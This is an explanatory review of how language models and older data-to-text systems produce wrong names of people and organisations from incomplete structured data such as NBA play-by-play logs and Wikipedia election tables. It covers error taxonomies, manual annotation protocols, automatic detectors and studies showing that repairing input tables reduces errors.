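# Hallucinated names of people and organisations in text generated from incomplete structured data

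## Data records, names and language models

Data-to-text generation is the task of producing text from structured data (Parikh, Wang and colleagues, *ToTTo*, 2020). The data may be a table, a log of events or a set of facts in a database, whereas translation and summarisation start from text. Sharma, Gogineni and Ramakrishnan (2024), in *Neural Methods for Data-to-text Generation*, list uses of data-to-text generation including weather forecasts, sports summaries, health care, stock market comments and video game dialogue. They also report that Bloomberg News generates a third of its content with Cyborg, an in-house system that turns financial reports into articles within seconds.

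Older programs first selected the facts worth mentioning and then put them into words. A language model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, does both at once. Nothing in its construction confines it to the data. In a match report, a wrong name does more harm than a clumsy verb because it gives the credit or blame to somebody else.

### From a logged event to a sentence

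The statistics site Basketball Reference publishes a log of an NBA basketball game, *Cleveland Cavaliers at Houston Rockets Play-By-Play, January 22, 2025* (2025). The entry for two seconds before the end of the first quarter shows the score, 32-39, and, in Houston's column, "C. Whitmore makes 3-pt jump shot from 23 ft (assist by F. VanVleet)".

That entry is a record, meaning one unit of structured data, and the clock, the score and the description are its fields. The clock field holds an atomic value, that is, one thing only. The description field does not, because a single string contains the shooter, the type of shot, its worth, its distance and the player who passed the ball. Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025), in *Input Matters*, a study at the University of Aberdeen, split such strings into separate columns. Under their column names the same event would look roughly like this:

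| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | 0:02.0 |
| Team | Houston Rockets |
| Primary player | Cam Whitmore |
| Secondary player | Fred VanVleet |
| Event type | Shot |
| Action type | Jump shot |
| Outcome | Made |
| Distance (ft) | 23 |
| Points scored | HOU: 3 |

Besides having a different layout, the table gives the players' first names, which the log entry reduces to initials. Splitting a string cannot turn "C." into "Cam", so the first name has to come from another source, such as a team roster or another provider's log. Basketball Reference has "J. Green" gaining possession at the opening jump ball, while the play-by-play table that CBS Sports printed with the Associated Press' *Sengun makes late free throws and Garland misses 2* (2025) has "Jalen Green". The abbreviation is therefore one provider's convention, and the fuller name was available for the same game.

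A program can flatten a record into a string before giving it to a language model. Chisholm, Radford and Hachey (2017), in *Learning to generate one-sentence biographies from Wikidata*, did this with entries from Wikidata, a database of facts that volunteers maintain. They wrote out each field's name followed by its value and trained a network to turn the sequence into the opening sentence of a biography. Current models often do not need this step. *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* (2024) describes experiments that put records into the prompt in the common file formats JSON, CSV and Markdown, with an instruction on what to write. Sundararajan and colleagues used a longer instruction, which told the model to act as a professional basketball reporter, write a summary of exactly 450 words, and use only the data provided, without outside assumptions. The log of the whole game followed, with more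 than 450 plays.

A careful writer might turn the Whitmore entry into "C. Whitmore hit a three-pointer with two seconds left to put Houston 39-32 ahead." Working from a raw log, the model Qwen2.5-72B instead described "a buzzer-beater by Christian Wood, who hit a 3-pointer" for Houston. A poster on the same experiment by Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2026) reproduces the passage. Wood did not play in the NBA that season, and the annotation gives Cam Whitmore as the correct player. Neither the paper nor the poster identifies the game, but the scores and players in the corrections match the log of 22 January.

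### The data that earlier systems learned from

Before models could follow instructions in a prompt, researchers trained a separate system for each kind of data, which required examples of data paired with text. Four datasets appear repeatedly in this research.

- RotoWire, which Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, introduced, pairs the statistical tables of NBA games with summaries by professional writers, on average 337 words long.
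- WikiBio, from Lebret, Grangier and Auli (2016), in *Neural Text Generation from Structured Data with Application to the Biography Domain*, pairs the infobox of a Wikipedia biography, the box of facts beside the article, with the article's first sentence.
- ToTTo pairs a Wikipedia table in which annotators have highlighted certain cells with one sentence describing those cells.
- WebNLG, which Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues (2017), in *The WebNLG Challenge*, offered as a common benchmark, pairs sets of three-part facts such as (Apollo 12, operator, NASA) with short texts that express them.

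The texts in RotoWire and WikiBio existed before anyone matched them with data, so they often contain information that the data do not. For ToTTo, Parikh and colleagues had annotators delete whatever the table did not support. In one of their examples, the original Wikipedia sentence about the sprinter Gabriele Becker began with her German under-23 title, which the table of international results did not contain, and referred to her only as "she". The annotator removed the title and replaced the pronoun with her name. Her name comes from the title of the page and appears in no row of the table, so a program that passed along only the rows would have left it out.

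### Two sources for a name

A language model writes a text piece by piece. At each step it assigns a probability to every piece in its vocabulary, adds one of them to the text, and starts again with the longer text. Lebret and colleagues set this out for whole words. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each conditioned on the words before it and, in data-to-text generation, on the record as well:

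P(w₁, …, w_T | record) = ∏ₜ P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁, record)

Present-day language models generate text in tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. A full name usually takes several tokens, and the model selects each one separately. After "Christian", "Wood" can easily be more probable than "Whitmore", whatever the log contains.

Each piece can come from the prompt, which is copying, or from parametric memory, which is recall. Parametric memory is what the model retains from training in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Some of the older systems kept the two apart by design. Lebret and colleagues gave their model "copy actions": besides its ordinary vocabulary it could choose a special item such as "the second word of the name field". That allowed it to write a surname outside its vocabulary. Wiseman and colleagues added a switch. In one version of their model, the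 probability of the next word is

P(word) = P(copy) × P(word | copy) + P(generate) × P(word | generate)

where every term also depends on the earlier words and the records. If the switch is set to copy, the values in the records compete only with one another for the next place in the sentence. In a rival version the same values competed with the whole vocabulary. The difference was large. When a separate program extracted the claims from the generated summaries and compared them with the data, 71% of the claims held up for the model with the separate switch and 47% for its rival.

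Copying names from the data does not guarantee accuracy. One of the better model's summaries includes the clause "the Rockets were able to out-rebound the Rockets", which uses only a name found in the data. Models can also copy from parts of the prompt outside the record. *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* reports that when the prompt included a sample of the desired output about another subject, the models carried people and things from the sample into their own texts.

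Today's general-purpose models have no explicit switch of this kind. Copying and recall both contribute to a single set of probabilities, and the finished text doesn't show which parts came from which. If a model wrote "Cam Whitmore" from the raw log, it could copy the surname but could only recall the first name. In this case, recall would have supplied the right answer. In "Christian Wood", only the initial matches the log. Why recall sometimes overrides a surname given in the prompt is a harder question about how these models work internally.

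### Faithful and factual

A text is faithful if the supplied record supports it, and factual if it is true of the world. Given only the raw log, "C. Whitmore hit a three-pointer" is both faithful and factual. "Cam Whitmore hit a three-pointer" is factual, but nothing in the log supports "Cam", so on a strict reading it is not faithful, even though readers may welcome the first name. If the scorer had entered the wrong player, a summary repeating the entry would be faithful but not factual. The sentence about Christian Wood is neither faithful nor factual.

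Parikh and colleagues define hallucination as text that is fluent but not faithful to its source, so even a true statement can be a hallucination if the source does not support it. *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* gives the example of a record for the Nokia 3310 telephone that lists colours and a display size. If a model adds that the telephone "is produced in Finland", the record does not show whether this is true, and the annotation scheme labels such claims "not checkable". They were common in the study's tests of small models from 2023. Short Wikidata entries gave the models little to report, and the models tended to add material. Their outputs on these entries averaged 1.01 uncheckable claims each, compared with 0.11 that contradicted the data.

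On their project page, Sundararajan and colleagues use "factual accuracy" to mean faithfulness to the input. Yet their correction of the Wood sentence says that he was not in the league that season, which a play-by-play log does not record. A judge with only the log could have noted that no Wood appears in it, but could not have supplied "Cam Whitmore" as the correction. This is not a serious fault in the study, since anyone who checks abbreviated names needs to know whom they stand for, but it means that an error count of this kind depends on some knowledge of basketball as well as on faithfulness to the input.

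### Templates and visible holes

A template is a ready-made sentence with slots that a program fills from the fields of a record. Wiseman and colleagues built one to compare with their neural networks. It had a sentence for the result and another for a player's points, shooting figures and rebounds, which the program filled in for the six highest scorers. By the same automatic check, 99% of its claims agreed with the data, against 72% for the best neural model on the same test games. Those networks date from 2017 and were far weaker than current models, so the size of the gap is only of historical interest. The template scored well because it can only copy from the record and has nothing to recall, which is still true of templates.

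Even so, the template's closing sentence gave the Dallas Mavericks as one team's next opponent and the Bulls as the other's, regardless of the game. Its programmers had adapted a typical closing sentence and left those two names in place. The automatic check looked for pairs of a name and a value, such as a team and its points, and this sentence contains none. A template can therefore print a name that the data doesn't support, but only if a person typed that name into it.

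When a field is empty, a carefully written program drops the sentence, while a carelessly written one prints a blank or the name of the slot. In August 2023 the *Columbus Dispatch*, an Ohio newspaper owned by Gannett, published slot names in a report on a high-school soccer match that Worthington Christian had won 2-1 against Westerville North. The opening sentence, quoted in Axios' *Dispatch pauses AI sports writing program* (2023), had WINNING_TEAM_MASCOT after one school's name and LOSING_TEAM_MASCOT after the other's, where the mascots belonged. CNN's *Gannett to pause AI experiment after botched high school sports articles* reports similar stories from the same supplier, Lede AI, in several other Gannett papers. Gannett paused the project, and Lede AI's chief executive, Jay Allred, told Fox News that errors or awkward phrasing had affected a very small number of the more than 1,000 articles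 the company produced for Gannett sites on 19 August.

No language model seems to have been involved, although the coverage treated this as a failure of artificial intelligence. In an interview for On the Media's *The Story Behind Gannett's AI Debacle*, Allred explained that the software sorted each game into a scenario, such as a blowout or a late comeback, and then put the variables into templates written entirely by people. He attributed the stray slot names to bugs in code written for Gannett, so the mascots may well have been in the data. Readers had also complained that one Dispatch story lacked players' names. The source was simple box-score data, and the templates did not fill in what was missing.

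A language model can fill the same gap with a guess. *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* reports that when weather records had no units, the models tended to guess them. This was harmless for temperatures, where the context usually made the unit clear, but a wind speed might be in kilometres per hour or metres per second, and the sentence read equally well either way. The researchers added units to the records before their final tests. A model may guess a missing mascot or first name in the same way, unless its instructions or training lead it to leave the gap. An editor can search a page for double square brackets before publication, but that search will not find a name the model has supplied, such as Christian Wood. To check the name, the editor has to know who played for Houston that night or go back to the log.

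## Kinds of wrong name and how they are counted

Searching the log quickly shows that the name Christian Wood is wrong, because no Wood appears in it. The same search would not catch a summary that credited VanVleet with Whitmore's shot, since both names are in the log, and it cannot show whether "C." stands for Cam. Different kinds of wrong name need different checks, so each kind needs its own definition.

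- An invented name is a name for a person or organisation that does not exist.
- An imported name belongs to a real person or organisation that is not in the record.
- A misattributed name is in the record, but the text attaches it to the wrong act or attribute.
- A guessed expansion is a full name that replaces an abbreviated one without support in the record.

The table applies them to the Whitmore entry and to a made-up election record. Only the Christian Wood example comes from a model.

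| Error | Record: "C. Whitmore makes 3-pt jump shot from 23 ft (assist by F. VanVleet)" | Record: A. Reid, LP, elected; M. Khan, Con, not elected; employers blank |
|---|---|---|
| Invented name | "Dale Whitcombe hit a three-pointer" (no such player) | "Reid, who works for Harrow & Pell" (no such firm) |
| Imported name | "Christian Wood hit a three-pointer" | "Reid, who works for Siemens" |
| Misattributed name | "F. VanVleet hit a three-pointer" | "Reid took the seat for Con" |
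| Guessed expansion | "Cam Whitmore hit a three-pointer" | "Reid took the seat for the Labour Party" |

An organisation's code, like a person's initials, can stand for more than one name. ATL is the Hawks in a basketball log and the Braves in a baseball one, and LP might be a Labour, Liberal or Libertarian party. Generated text can also misname organisations when nothing is abbreviated. Kanerva, Rönnqvist and colleagues (2019), in *Template-free Data-to-Text Generation of Finnish Sports News*, trained a network on ice hockey statistics. One of its reports misattributed a name, beginning "Ilves won Ilves" although the record had Blues beating Ilves in overtime. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, examined basketball summaries from three networks whose data did not include the next fixture. The networks named an opponent anyway, usually the wrong one. These names were imported,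 because the opponents were real clubs from outside the record.

The definitions overlap only when a model expands an initial into the name of a player who doesn't exist, such as "Carl Whitmore" for "C. Whitmore". It makes sense to count this as a guessed expansion rather than an invention, because the remedy is to supply the full name, and to note separately whether the guess was right.

### Other ways of dividing hallucinations

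Summarisation researchers have long divided hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which add something the source neither supports nor contradicts. A misattributed name is intrinsic. An employer written into a blank field is extrinsic, whether the firm is real or made up, and so is a correct first name written for an initial. The Wood sentence is hard to classify because it contradicts the log, which lists the shot as Whitmore's, but uses a name that isn't in the log. Careful annotators could disagree about the label, and neither label would show that Wood is a real player, a fact that might lead a reader to believe the sentence.

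*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar division and adds another for errors about the world. Its taxonomy has 11 types. Under faithfulness, "Contradiction with Input Content" and "Baseless Information" roughly match intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination. Under factuality, a "Fabricated Entity" is a name, concept or object with no basis in reality, and "Fictional Attribution" is made-up information about a real entity, such as a quotation. An invented name is a Fabricated Entity, but an imported name has no type of its own. A checker who has only the record might class it as Baseless Information, while for one who knows the season's squads it is closer to a "Factual Recall Error", a fact the model recalled incorrectly.

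That last type is also hard for software to detect. Xu and colleagues trained a detector on about 90,000 synthetic examples, and it chose the correct label for 83% of their test items. For Factual Recall Errors, however, its F1, which combines the share of errors a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are justified, was only 35.9 out of 100. The detector often marked such errors as correct, which Xu and colleagues attributed mainly to a lack of background knowledge.

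In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a test called HaluText, which asks models to find false statements in encyclopedia-style passages and answers. Statements are judged against facts about the world rather than against a record. They use "Misattribution" for moving an attribute, relation or event from one entity to another, and "Detail Invention" for adding plausible entities, events or details that do not exist. They would class the Wood sentence as a Misattribution, because it moves the shot from Whitmore to Wood. Under the definitions above, Wood is an imported name, because a misattributed name has to come from the record. Rates of "misattribution" from the two kinds of study are therefore not comparable.

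### Hard cases

One of the logs in the basketball study has "L. James makes 3-pt jump shot from 25 ft". If a summary has "LeBron James", the first name is a guess, though a correct one. It counts as an error if the summary must match the data, but not if it only has to be true in the real world, which is the standard Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023) argue for in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*. Their example is a record that shows the Memphis Grizzlies playing at home but doesn't include the location. A writer who places the game in Memphis will nearly always be right, yet a strict comparison with the data would count every such sentence as wrong. They add that annotators who know the sport find truth easier to check than agreement with the data, and that nobody can list everything available to a system that draws on databases and the internet.

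These are good reasons in sports reporting, but with names the choice makes the error count depend partly on how well known the people in the data are. When a model guesses, it is more likely to get an obscure player wrong than a famous one, and only wrong guesses count as errors. A model that does well on NBA stars could do much worse on a table of first-time election candidates without behaving any differently.

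A correct surname with a wrong first name is a guessed expansion only if the record had just an initial. Kanerva and colleagues' network credited a goal to "Linda Rajahuhta" when the record gave the scorer as Annina Rajahuhta and one of the assists to Linda Välimäki. This is an invented name because nobody in the record has it, but a program that looked up each word separately would accept it because both words are there.

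The network made the name Linda Rajahuhta by combining two women's names. Someone in Finland may have that name, but she did not score for Ilves. The error is still an invention rather than an import, because the text does not describe an existing person. The reverse error, in which a correct name is given someone else's facts, is harder to notice. Suppose a record lists a local councillor called Michael Jordan, and the model adds that he won six NBA titles. The name is correct, so none of the four classes applies to it, and comparing names does not reveal the error.

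Suppose a record shows only that a company has recalled a heater, and the generated text quotes "Sarah Miller, a spokeswoman for the company". If there is no such spokeswoman, Miller is an invented name, or a Fabricated Entity in Xu and colleagues' terms. The company's name is correct, but the text attributes to it a statement it never made, so the same sentence also contains a Fictional Attribution. If the model has reproduced the name of a real press officer, the name is imported, but the quotation is still false.

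It can be impossible to tell these cases apart without asking the company, because failing to find a person does not prove that she does not exist. Qiu and colleagues tested models on 1,000 descriptions of fabricated entities, half in English and half in Chinese. Gemini3.1-Pro and GPT5.4 often answered that they were uncertain about the English ones, so they identified relatively few as fabrications. Some smaller models identified more, which Qiu and colleagues suggest may reflect overconfidence. Uncertainty is often the right answer for an unfamiliar name. A checker who has the record only has to check whether the name is in it.

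### Counting by hand

Much of the manual counting in this field follows a protocol from Thomson and Reiter's *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (2020). Annotators mark each wrong stretch of words, give it a category and write a correction. The category Name covers people, places, organisations and days of the week. Context covers wording that leads the reader to a wrong conclusion. In the paper's example, "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points" follows a sentence about Marc Gasol's points for the Grizzlies. Thomas did score 15, but for the Phoenix Suns.

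Three annotators read each text, and the majority decides. In 21 stories from early neural networks, they found 418 errors, including 105 Name errors. All three agreed on 75 of these. In 21 of the other 30, the third annotator had marked no error, and Thomson and Reiter judged that most such omissions were oversights.

Some sentences can be corrected in more than one way. If "Lou Williams scored 30 points and had six rebounds" gives him another player's figures, either the name is wrong or both numbers are. Annotators must choose the correction with the fewest errors, so they mark a single Name error here. The rule was harder to apply to "Dwyane Dragic", who appeared in one network's output as a Toronto Raptor with 22 points. Two annotators took him for Goran Dragić of the Miami Heat and marked seven errors, while the third took him for Lou Williams of the Raptors and marked nine. The output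 doesn't show which player the sentence is about, and there may be no answer.

Annotators can also miss small additions to a name. Thomson and colleagues show a sentence that a network generated from a table of US senators. The table has "William E. Crow (R)", but the sentence has "William E. Crow, Jr." They mark the wrong dates as errors but not the added "Jr.", which they repeat in their suggested correction.

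Most Name errors in this work concern teams or weekdays, not people. In the 60 annotated texts that Thomson and Reiter analysed in 2021, the 317 Name errors included 162 teams, 128 weekdays and 21 players. Another 50 errors involving players were among the 51 in the Context category. A reader who took the Name total as a count of wrong people would overstate that category's player errors fifteenfold and miss 50 of the 71 errors involving players.

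Sundararajan and colleagues kept both categories in the basketball study but extended Context to actions attributed to players who took no part in the period or game. "Christian Wood" is therefore a Context error, even though the sentence is false. On their project page, "LeBron James" in place of Jaylen Brown is a Name error. Their Context category roughly covers imported names, and misattributed names fall under Name. Counting the wrong people in their summaries would require adding the two categories and then removing the places and teams.

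One of the authors annotated all 180 summaries, and a second annotator independently read nine of them. In those nine, the two annotators marked 21 Name errors between them and agreed on 15, or 71.4%. They agreed on six of nine Context errors, or 66.6%. Overall agreement was 80.3%, largely because they agreed on 108 of 112 number errors. Without number errors, agreement falls to 43 of 76, or 57%. The samples are also very small, so the 95% confidence interval for agreement on Name errors runs from roughly 50% to 86%.

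Only one person read the remaining 171 summaries, and a single reader misses some errors. Thomson and colleagues checked the annotations of the older texts and found that each annotator had caught between 82% and 87% of the errors, and any two together had caught more than 95%. The name counts in the basketball study are therefore more likely to be too low than too high. Thomson and Reiter (2022) also compared three rounds of annotation with the same annotators and systems, and found that the average totals were consistent but the counts by category varied more.

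Thomson and colleagues applied nearly the same procedure to 40 human-written professional basketball summaries and found an average of 0.25 Name errors per text. The three networks, which date from 2017 to 2020, averaged between 5.5 and 6.5.

### Two earlier counts

Kanerva and colleagues had their network describe 510 events from 59 hockey games, and 78 of the descriptions contained a factual error. Wrong team or player names were the most common kind, with 25 errors, followed by the wrong type or score of a goal, with 24. The network had been trained only on hockey reports and could copy words from its input, so it probably wasn't drawing on memorised names of famous players. It got names wrong while assembling them from the record, as with Linda Rajahuhta, or "Dehner Dehner" for Jeremy Dehner.

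*Beyond Traditional Benchmarks* reports a 2024 count of errors in text from three small open models, Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr. Depending on the model, human annotators found at least one error in 76% to 86% of the outputs, and GPT-4, used as an automatic annotator, found at least one in 89% to 94%. The researchers merged wrong names and wrong numbers into one category to simplify annotation, so the number of wrong names is unknown. The human annotators and GPT-4 each marked about 21% of the words as erroneous, but both marked the same word in only about 6% of cases, so they could agree that a text contained an error without agreeing on which name was wrong. The models were far weaker than today's, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

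### Automatic measures and what they miss

Annotating a 300-word story under the 2020 protocol cost about $30, so researchers have looked for cheaper methods. Wiseman and colleagues had already used a program that extracted claims and compared them with the data. When Thomson and Reiter tested an extended version against their annotators, it found only 38.8% of the Name errors. The best fully automatic entry in their 2021 competition, from Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University, found 75% of Name errors but none of the Context errors. It checked each sentence separately, so it could not detect that the previous sentence was about the other team.

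Entity-Based Semantic Adequacy asks whether the text mentions everything in the record. Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2021), in *Entity-Based Semantic Adequacy for Data-to-Text Generation*, define it for sets of three-part facts, like those in WebNLG, as

ESA = |E_T| / |E_R|

where E_R is the set of entities in the record and E_T is the subset that the text mentions. To find the mentions, their program combines software that links names to a database, approximate matching of spellings, and rules for pronouns and dates. Against manual annotations it had a recall of 0.74 and a precision of 0.75. In other words, it found 74% of the mentions, and 75% of what it found was correct. In the outputs of 16 systems from 2020, an average of 17% of texts left out at least one entity.

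The measure is suited to detecting omitted names but largely misses added ones. In one of Faille and colleagues' examples, a record about Lady Anne Monson became a sentence about the birthplace of "Joh Davutoglu". The score falls because Monson is missing, but it would fall just as far if the sentence named nobody. Swapping two names from the record doesn't lower the score, since both are still there. The approximate matching is also lenient, accepting a name if the number of changed letters divided by the length is no more than 0.4. Turning "Linda Rajahuhta" into "Annina Rajahuhta" takes four changes in 16 characters, or 0.25, so the invented scorer would count as a mention of the real one.

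The same researchers labelled such near misses separately in a later paper, *Probing Omissions and Distortions in Transformer-based RDF-to-Text Models* (Faille, Gatt and Gardent, 2024). They call an entity distorted if the text gets its name partly wrong, as when "Nurhan Atasoy" became "Guran Ataturk". Distortions also include wrong numbers and units. Annotators found 9,034 distortions in 12,886 texts, but a program had already flagged a missing entity in each of these texts, so the rate does not apply to outputs in general. Pairs of annotators reached a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of between 0.56 and 0.69.

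Faille and colleagues then tried to detect the errors inside the model using two probes, which are simple tests of whether a model's internal numbers carry some piece of information. One probe compared the model's encoding of a whole record with its encoding of the record minus one entity. The other was a small classifier trained on the encodings. In most cases, both distinguished omitted or distorted entities from correctly mentioned ones. The method requires access to the model's internals, and it starts from the entities in the record, so it cannot find a name that is not there, such as Christian Wood.

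Span detectors start from the text instead and can in principle mark any wrong name. Dong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SOPO*, score them by characters. Precision is the share of the marked characters that are really wrong, recall is the share of the wrong characters that the detector marked, and

span-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the error is "Christian Wood" (14 characters) and a detector marks "a buzzer-beater by Christian Wood" (33 characters), recall is 1, precision is 0.42 and the score is 0.60. Marking only "Christian" scores 0.78. An editor would find either mark useful, so a moderate score does not always mean the detector missed the name.

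Dong and colleagues' detector reached a span-F1 of 66.0 out of 100 on the data-to-text part of RAGTruth, a collection of model outputs with hand-marked hallucinations. It scored 92.0 when it only had to detect whether a text contained any hallucination. This easier task makes detectors look better than they are. TruLens, another detector, scored 79.0 on it although a third of its alarms were false. None of these figures is broken down by type of error, so they do not show how often a detector finds a wrong name.

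A checker that first picks out the names in a text and then looks them up in the record may also fail to recognise some names, and it won't check the ones it misses. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected about 12,000 real but uncommon human names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, mineral, syndrome or bacterium. For example, "Albanir" resembles Albania, and "Adomite" resembles the mineral adamite. They put the names into short passages that could describe either a person or a thing, and asked 12 language models to find the people. Recall was 20% to 40% lower than for popular American first names. The passages were ambiguous by design, so a name in a clearer sentence, such as "Adomite scored twice", would be easier to recognise.

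## Missing and merged fields in tables

A name can be checked against a table only if the table contains the name and shows what it belongs to, and many tables do not. *Auto-Fill* (2026), a paper on predicting missing values, cites earlier reports that up to 45% of real-world tables have missing cells. Even a table with no empty cells can leave a writer guessing if it combines several facts in one cell or has unclear headers.

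| Problem | Example | What the model has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Absent cell | A film's year, title and role, but no actor | Who played the part |
| Several values in one cell | "Dan Sullivan (Republican) 48.0% Mark Begich (Democratic) 45.8%", then two more candidates | Which party and share belong to which person |
| Missing or symbolic header | A column headed "±" that contains −11.5 | What the number measures |
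| Absent rival | One candidate's 49.6%, without the opponent's share | Who won |
| Unexplained organisation code | "LP" beside a candidate | Which party it is |

When a name is missing from a table, a model may bring one in from elsewhere or invent one. Merged cells, unclear headers and missing competitors more often lead to misattribution, because the table contains names but does not show which facts belong to them. When the table gives a code instead of a name, the model may guess what the code stands for.

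Missing values can also be hard to recognise. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) describes "disguised missing values", placeholders such as "Unknown" or -99 that fill a cell without supplying the information. Similar entries can appear where nothing is missing. In the tables that Sundararajan and colleagues made from basketball logs, "N/A" in the column for the secondary player means that the play involved no second player, so a model that supplied a name there would add someone who wasn't involved.

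### The election-table study

*Improving Factual Accuracy of Neural Table-to-Text Output by Addressing Input Problems* (Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter, 2024), an earlier study at Aberdeen, provides the most detailed evidence on these problems. Its error rates are out of date because it used T5, a Google model from 2019, and Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. But its method is still useful. The researchers repaired a faulty table, ran the same model again and counted the remaining errors.

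The tables came from the politics part of ToTTo, which gives a model only the highlighted cells of a Wikipedia table, with their headers and the page title. A cell missing from the input was therefore often in the original table, and the researchers could add it back.

For a pilot, they trained two sizes of T5 on ToTTo and had each describe 754 tables. T5-base made factual errors in 124 descriptions (about 17%) and left something out, without making an error, in another 272 (36%). For T5-large, the figures were 86 (11%) and 218 (29%). The researchers traced the 210 descriptions with errors back to their tables, found six recurring problems there, and fixed what they could by hand.

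- Several values in one cell. They gave each candidate a separate row, with columns for party and share of the vote.
- Results written as sentences, such as "Incumbent lost renomination. New senator elected." They could separate the candidates in the next column but not simplify the sentences.
- Cells left out of the input. They added them from the full table.
- Long tables. They set a limit of 20 rows and 10 columns, so a list of 435 members of Congress shrank to its first ten and last ten.
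- Symbols and abbreviations. They wrote out headers such as "±" and the names of party coalitions.
- Lists of politicians. They filled in missing names, parties and votes but did not change the order.

The table of the 2014 Senate elections had several values merged into one cell. T5-base wrote from it that Sullivan defeated Begich "45.8% to 3.7%", which are the shares of Begich and the Libertarian candidate. Once each value had its own column, the model correctly reported Sullivan's share as 48.0%. However, the repaired table also left out everyone below second place, so the model had fewer people to confuse.

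For the main experiment, the researchers ran both T5 models on the repaired versions of the 210 samples. They also ran two sizes of Llama 2 on the original and repaired versions of 40 difficult samples from this set. The Name category here covers politicians, parties and places.

| Model | Samples | Name errors before and after | All errors before and after | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
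| T5-base | 210 | 13 → 3 | 134 → 51 | 62% |
| T5-large | 210 | 12 → 2 | 95 → 41 | 57% |
| T5-base | 40 | 7 → 3 | 48 → 26 | 46% |
| T5-large | 40 | 6 → 2 | 36 → 17 | 53% |
| Llama 2-7B | 40 | 2 → 1 | 50 → 24 | 52% |
| Llama 2-13B | 40 | 3 → 0 | 45 → 11 | 76% |

The paper's headline figure is a 52% to 76% reduction in errors, depending on the model. For T5, this figure uses the larger set. Name errors were a small part of the reduction, accounting for 10 of the 83 errors that disappeared from T5-base's output and 3 of the 34 that disappeared from Llama 2-13B's. The categories listed for Llama 2-13B add up to 44 errors before repair, not the printed 45.

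The T5 totals understate the effect of the repairs in one respect. They include 20 errors for T5-base and 21 for T5-large in which the model dropped letters from names, such as "Pawe Gra" for the Polish politician Paweł Graś. The repairs did not address these errors, and their number did not change. Without them, the totals fell by 73% for both models. A reader would call "Pawe Gra" a wrong name, but the study counts it separately as a "non-English" error.

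### The 1996 Norton and Simonds table

The paper's first example concerns the 1996 election in which Eleanor Holmes Norton kept her seat as the District of Columbia's delegate to the House of Representatives. The table below sets out both candidates' details and marks those that the model did not receive:

| Detail | Eleanor Holmes Norton (inc.) | Sprague Simonds |
|---|---|---|
| Party | Democratic (left out) | Republican |
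| Votes | 134,996 (left out) | 11,306 (left out) |
| Share in % | 90.00 (left out) | 7.54 |

The flattened string contained only the four highlighted values out of eight, in this order: Norton's name, "Republican", Simonds's name and 7.54. It included no party or percentage for Norton, and the only percentage came right after her opponent's name. From this, Llama 2-13B wrote "Eleanor Holmes Norton (inc.) won with 7.54% of the vote" and gave Simonds 22.38%, a figure that is not in the table.

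After the researchers added "Democratic" and 90.00, the model correctly wrote that Norton, the Democratic candidate, had won with 90% and that Simonds had received 7.54%.

Both candidates' names were right both times, so this is an example of missing cells producing wrong numbers. The same could happen with names. If a sentence needs a name that the input lacks, the model may use somebody else's or make one up. A wrong surname would usually be harder to notice than these numbers. Even without the table, a reader might wonder how anybody won with 7.54%, and would see that the two shares add up to less than 30%.

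### Favouring the first-listed politician

Sundararajan and colleagues observed that the models tended to favour the politician whose name came first, in the page title or the highlighted cells, even if that person had lost. The Wikipedia page on Ling Ling Chang has a table of the 2016 California Senate race, which she lost to Josh Newman by 49.6% to 50.4%. The original input lacked Newman's share, and both T5 models wrote that Chang had defeated him. With his share restored, both reported that she had lost.

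Adding data did not always help. Chuck DeVore came third in a Republican primary for the US Senate, with 19.3% against Carly Fiorina's 56.4%. After the repair supplied every candidate's party and share of the vote, T5-base still wrote that DeVore had defeated Fiorina, and it printed her 56.4% beside her name. T5-large wrote that he lost to all four rivals, although he had beaten two of them. Joseph Haslet lost the elections for governor of Delaware in 1804 and 1807, both times by 48% to 52%. Even after the repair, both T5 models wrote that he won both elections, and Llama 2-13B corrected only the 1807 result. Of the 11 tables with lists of politicians, Llama 2-7B still made errors on eight after repair, and Llama 2-13B on two.

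These are misattributed names, since the text credits a person in the record with somebody else's victory. The study's Name count excludes most of them. Changing "defeated" to "lost to" corrects the sentence about Chang, so the verb is annotated as a Word error. Word errors, the largest category, fell from 62 to 20 for T5-base and from 31 to 12 for T5-large. An unknown share of that drop came from no longer crediting politicians with a rival's win.

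It is less certain that position causes the preference, because the researchers never varied the order. Chang, DeVore and Haslet were each the subject of the page their table came from, so their names were in the title, at the start of the input. Newman's row comes above Chang's, yet the models favoured Chang. This suggests that the title mattered more than the order of the rows, but it could have mattered because it came first or because it identified the person the sentence should be about. Wikipedia biographies are also more likely to report victories than defeats, and Haslet did later become governor. The researchers suggest that T5 learned the pattern from ToTTo's training examples, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama 2-13B, which had no such training, also made Chang the winner before the repair. Swapping the rows without changing the title, and then changing the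 title, would help to separate these possibilities.

### Party abbreviations

A party code can also lead a model to produce a string that names no party. In an example from the annotation guidelines, a model turned an abbreviated party name into "GSSSDULSVDHSS" and reported that it had gained 5.31% of the vote. The study classes this error as Other, a category that also includes unfinished sentences and misplaced punctuation. After repairs that included writing out the coalition names, Other errors fell from five to two for T5-base and from two to none for T5-large. The paper does not report how many of these errors involved parties.

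The study also doesn't count guessed expansions separately, so it gives no estimate of how often models expand codes wrongly. An editor would notice "GSSSDULSVDHSS" immediately, but "Labour Party" would look normal even if LP meant the Liberal Party. The study still gives good reason to expand codes before generation.

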